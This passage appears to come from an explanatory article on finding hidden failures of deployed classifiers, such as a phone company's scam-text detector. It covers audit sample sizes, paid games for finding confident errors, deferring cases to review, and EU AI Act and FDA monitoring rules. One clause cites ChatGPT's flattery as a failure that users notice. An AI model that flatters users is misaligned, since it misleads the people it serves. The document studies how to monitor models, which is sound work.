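because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. The company has to read 299 texts if 1% of them are scams, and 2,995 if 0.1% are. At 20 seconds a text, the larger sample takes about 17 hours of work. The number doesn't depend on how many texts the company carries, so audits are relatively cheap for large companies.

This is far fewer than the 10 million texts the statistical test needed at the same prevalence, even though the test was built to detect a known pattern. The audit needs fewer because a reader can use the whole message, while the test only counted requests for a reply. If the company carries a million texts a day and audits 2,995 of them, it will probably see the scam on the first day, when about 1,000 copies have arrived.

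A single copy may look like an oddity, so the company might want enough texts to reveal a pattern. If 0.1% of texts are copies, it would need about 6,300 texts for a 95% chance of seeing at least three copies.

Audits take a lot of work when misses are very rare. *Beat the Machine*, by Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, gives the example of a system that keeps advertisements off web pages containing hate speech. If 0.1% of pages contain it and the classifier is right 95% of the time on each kind of page, the classifier misses hate speech on only one page in 20,000. Staff would have to read about 57,000 of the pages it passed to have a 95% chance of finding one miss.

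Audits solve the problem of selective labels because they pick texts at random instead of relying on the detector or the customers to pick them. In the earlier example, the company caught 970 scams and missed 1,030, but measured its recall as 92.4%. Suppose it passed 103,000 texts in all. An audit of 1,000 of them would find about ten scams, so the company could estimate that it had missed about 1,030. The audit could easily find four or 16 by chance, which would put the estimated recall at 70% or 37%, but the company would still learn that its measured recall was much too high. It can also add the audited texts to its training data with correct labels.

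All of this assumes that the auditors recognise every scam they read. If they recognise only one in ten, they need a sample ten times as large, or about 30,000 texts if 0.1% are scams. If they recognise none, no sample is large enough, and a clean audit gives the company false reassurance. This is a serious problem, because people recognised only 24% of the new bots in Cresci and colleagues' study and about half of the recent AI-generated videos in Shykula and colleagues'. Auditors can also mistake honest texts for scams. If they do this with 1% of honest texts when 0.1% of all texts are scams, about ten in every 11 texts they report will be honest.

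Auditors judge a message more accurately when they have information beyond its text. They could phone the owner of the hijacked account to ask about the urgent bill, or compare a group of accounts, because coordinated bots can look normal individually. These checks take minutes instead of seconds. Reading private messages also intrudes on customers' privacy, so a phone company might have to limit its audits to customers who agree to them.

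### Paying people to fool the system

A company can pay people to look for rare mistakes instead of waiting for them to turn up in a sample. In 2011, Attenberg and colleagues tested this as a game, using one classifier for hate speech on web pages and another for adult content. Players, recruited through an online marketplace for small jobs, submitted the addresses of pages they thought the classifier would get wrong. They earned one cent for every five pages and up to 50 cents for each confirmed mistake.

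The first version worked poorly because players had to wait up to several hours for other people to judge each page and couldn't tell how they were doing. The researchers then had the classifier respond immediately. Players now submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, which were easy to find but not what the researchers wanted. Some cheated by submitting random pages and always claiming the classifier was wrong.

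The final version gave players separate tasks for the two kinds of mistake. Players also earned more when the classifier was more confident in its wrong answer, so the biggest rewards went to the errors that a company is least likely to find by checking cases where the classifier is unsure.

Attenberg and colleagues compared the game with a standard audit in which students checked pages from across the range of confidence scores. The students found classifier mistakes in 16% of pages for adult content and 9% for hate speech, compared with over 25% and 27% of the pages that players submitted. A quarter of the mistakes that players found were offensive pages that the classifier had called harmless with 100% confidence, while most of the mistakes students found were near misses.

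The comparison doesn't show which method takes less work per mistake found, because players could see the classifier's answer before deciding whether to submit a page, and the figures leave out the pages they looked at and rejected. But the players did find whole kinds of page that the classifier misjudged and the audit had largely missed. The evidence is that a model trained on the players' finds performed well on their other finds and poorly on the students' finds.

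Later researchers tried to direct the search. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) describes an algorithm that divides inputs into groups and has people label a few from each. It then has them label more from the groups where more of the model's confident predictions have proved wrong. This method relies less on people's imagination, but it can only find mistakes in data the company has already collected.

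*A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* combines the two methods. It summarises a model's confident predictions as simple rules, then asks workers to find exceptions to each one. For the phone company's small detector, one rule would be that texts without links from old accounts are legitimate. Anyone who has heard of hijacked accounts could quickly think of an exception.

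Other projects have applied the idea to different kinds of data. Android Police's *machine learning faces its toughest challenge yet discerning doughnuts from bagels* (2021) describes a challenge in which Google asked the public to search a large photograph collection, across 24 labels, for images that models confidently got wrong. *Do Not Trust a Model Because It is Confident* (2022) looked for confident mistakes in two models that predict which students will succeed in a course. It found that they were a serious problem across six courses, even though students weren't trying to deceive the models.

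Experts may anticipate manipulation that ordinary players would not. In an interview with the NYU Center for Data Science, Ipeirotis described a system for detecting misconduct in financial institutions. Its developers had records of past misconduct and also asked independent financial analysts to invent cases that nobody had caught yet.

A paid search can show that a weakness exists but not how often anyone exploits it, because its findings aren't a random sample. People may also invent scams that no criminal would send, or miss one that is already spreading. A public game with instant feedback would also help scammers, who could test their messages without buying any phones. The phone company would do better to invite people it trusts and limit how many messages each can try.

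### When to leave the decision to someone else

A detector can send some cases for review instead of deciding them all itself. Suppose a review costs 50 cents and always gives the right answer, and a missed scam costs customers $20 on average, since most people don't fall for it. Review is worthwhile if the probability of a scam is above 2.5%, because 2.5% of $20 is 50 cents. This works well for doubtful messages if the probabilities are accurate.

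The detector gives the hijacked account's text about the urgent bill a 2% probability of being a scam, so it passes the text without review. If 30% of such texts are now scams, the expected loss is $6 per text, but no one can tell this from the detector's score. Herzog and colleagues found a related problem with malware, where holding back uncertain predictions often made the remaining ones worse.

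Refusing to decide is more useful once the company has found a weakness by other means. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* suggests withholding a model's decision whenever an input falls into a group where people have already found confident mistakes. After an audit, for example, the phone company could stop automatically passing texts that come from old accounts and ask for urgent payment. If these made up 0.5% of a million daily texts, reviewing them would cost $2,500 a day. A cheaper option is to deliver them with a warning to phone the sender before paying.

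The warning works because the customer can get information the company doesn't have. A chatbot that checks suspicious texts can likewise say it can't tell from the words alone and suggest that the customer ring the bank. Refusal is less useful when nobody else has better information or when waiting is dangerous. A hospital can't postpone treatment for sepsis until its model's prediction is more certain.

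### Failures that outsiders found

Some mistakes come to light without anyone looking for them. Attenberg and colleagues point out that customers eventually notice credit card fraud on their accounts, but a company usually never learns that its classifier has passed a page of hate speech as harmless. A company can rely on complaints to find mistakes that people will notice, such as ChatGPT's flattery, but not ones like the AI-written comments on Reddit.

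Journalists can use evidence that isn't in a detector's data. In "The Follower Factory" (2018), *The New York Times* used business and court records to show that the company Devumi had sold Twitter followers from a stock of at least 3.5 million automated accounts. Those records identified the seller and its customers, which no analysis of a single account could have done. But investigations like this take months and cover only a few targets.

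Public databases of AI incidents usually record failures that somebody has already reported elsewhere, so few failures are first discovered through them. They are more useful to other companies that may have the same problem. A bank that reads about a new trick used against a competitor can search its own records for it, or add it to its tests, before its customers complain.

### What regulators require

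The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data on the systems' performance throughout their lifetime, following a written plan. Providers must also report serious incidents, in most cases within 15 days of learning of them. Most of the high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

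These duties would probably not cover the phone company's detector. The Act lists credit scoring among its high-risk uses, but that entry excludes systems for detecting financial fraud. The duty to report incidents also does little about silent failures, because it begins only when the provider knows that something has happened. The duty to monitor could expose them, depending on what the monitoring plan measures. A plan that tracked only complaints and accuracy on old data would miss them.

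In the United States, makers of medical devices must report deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused, generally within 30 days of learning of them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) encourages makers of medical software to monitor the software's performance in real use with statistically valid methods, but this guidance isn't binding.

Few companies appear to have followed this advice. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review which found that only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools included a plan for surveillance after release. The review relied on company reports, so some companies may have had plans that they didn't publish. Dolin and colleagues add that much of the existing monitoring consists of occasional manual checks by clinicians, who may not notice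 a decline until patients have been harmed.

One proposal is a sequence of formal tests with known error rates. A hospital first tests whether its patients' data have changed. If they have, it tests whether the model's performance has fallen by more than a margin chosen in advance, then looks for the groups of patients most affected. Its proponents prefer this to a model that updates itself continuously, because such a model still needs frequent labels, can lose accuracy without anyone noticing, and makes it hard to establish later which version made a particular mistake. One weakness is that if the first step tests only the inputs, the hospital won't go on to check performance when the correct answers have changed but the inputs haven't.

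The main objection is the cost of labels, which Dolin and colleagues acknowledge as an open problem. Suppose a sepsis model is meant to catch 80% of cases, and a hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 70%, with a 5% false-alarm rate. The hospital would need about 109 patients with sepsis. If one patient in 20 develops sepsis, that takes about 2,200 hospital stays, or more than five months for a hospital with 5,000 stays a year. Detecting the same fall in a group that makes up a fifth of the hospital's patients would take more than two years. Several hospitals using the same model could get an answer sooner by pooling their results, but this could hide a problem that affects only one of them.

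Dolin and colleagues suggest reducing the number of labels needed by using substitutes, such as billing codes, or by labelling the cases where the model is least certain. Billing codes are cheap, but their relationship to patients' health can change too. Labelling uncertain cases is efficient if the errors are among them. Attenberg and colleagues object that it directs attention away from confident mistakes, which are the ones a company doesn't know about. A hospital or phone company with a small labelling budget could still spend part of it on uncertain cases if it reserves the rest for randomly chosen ones.
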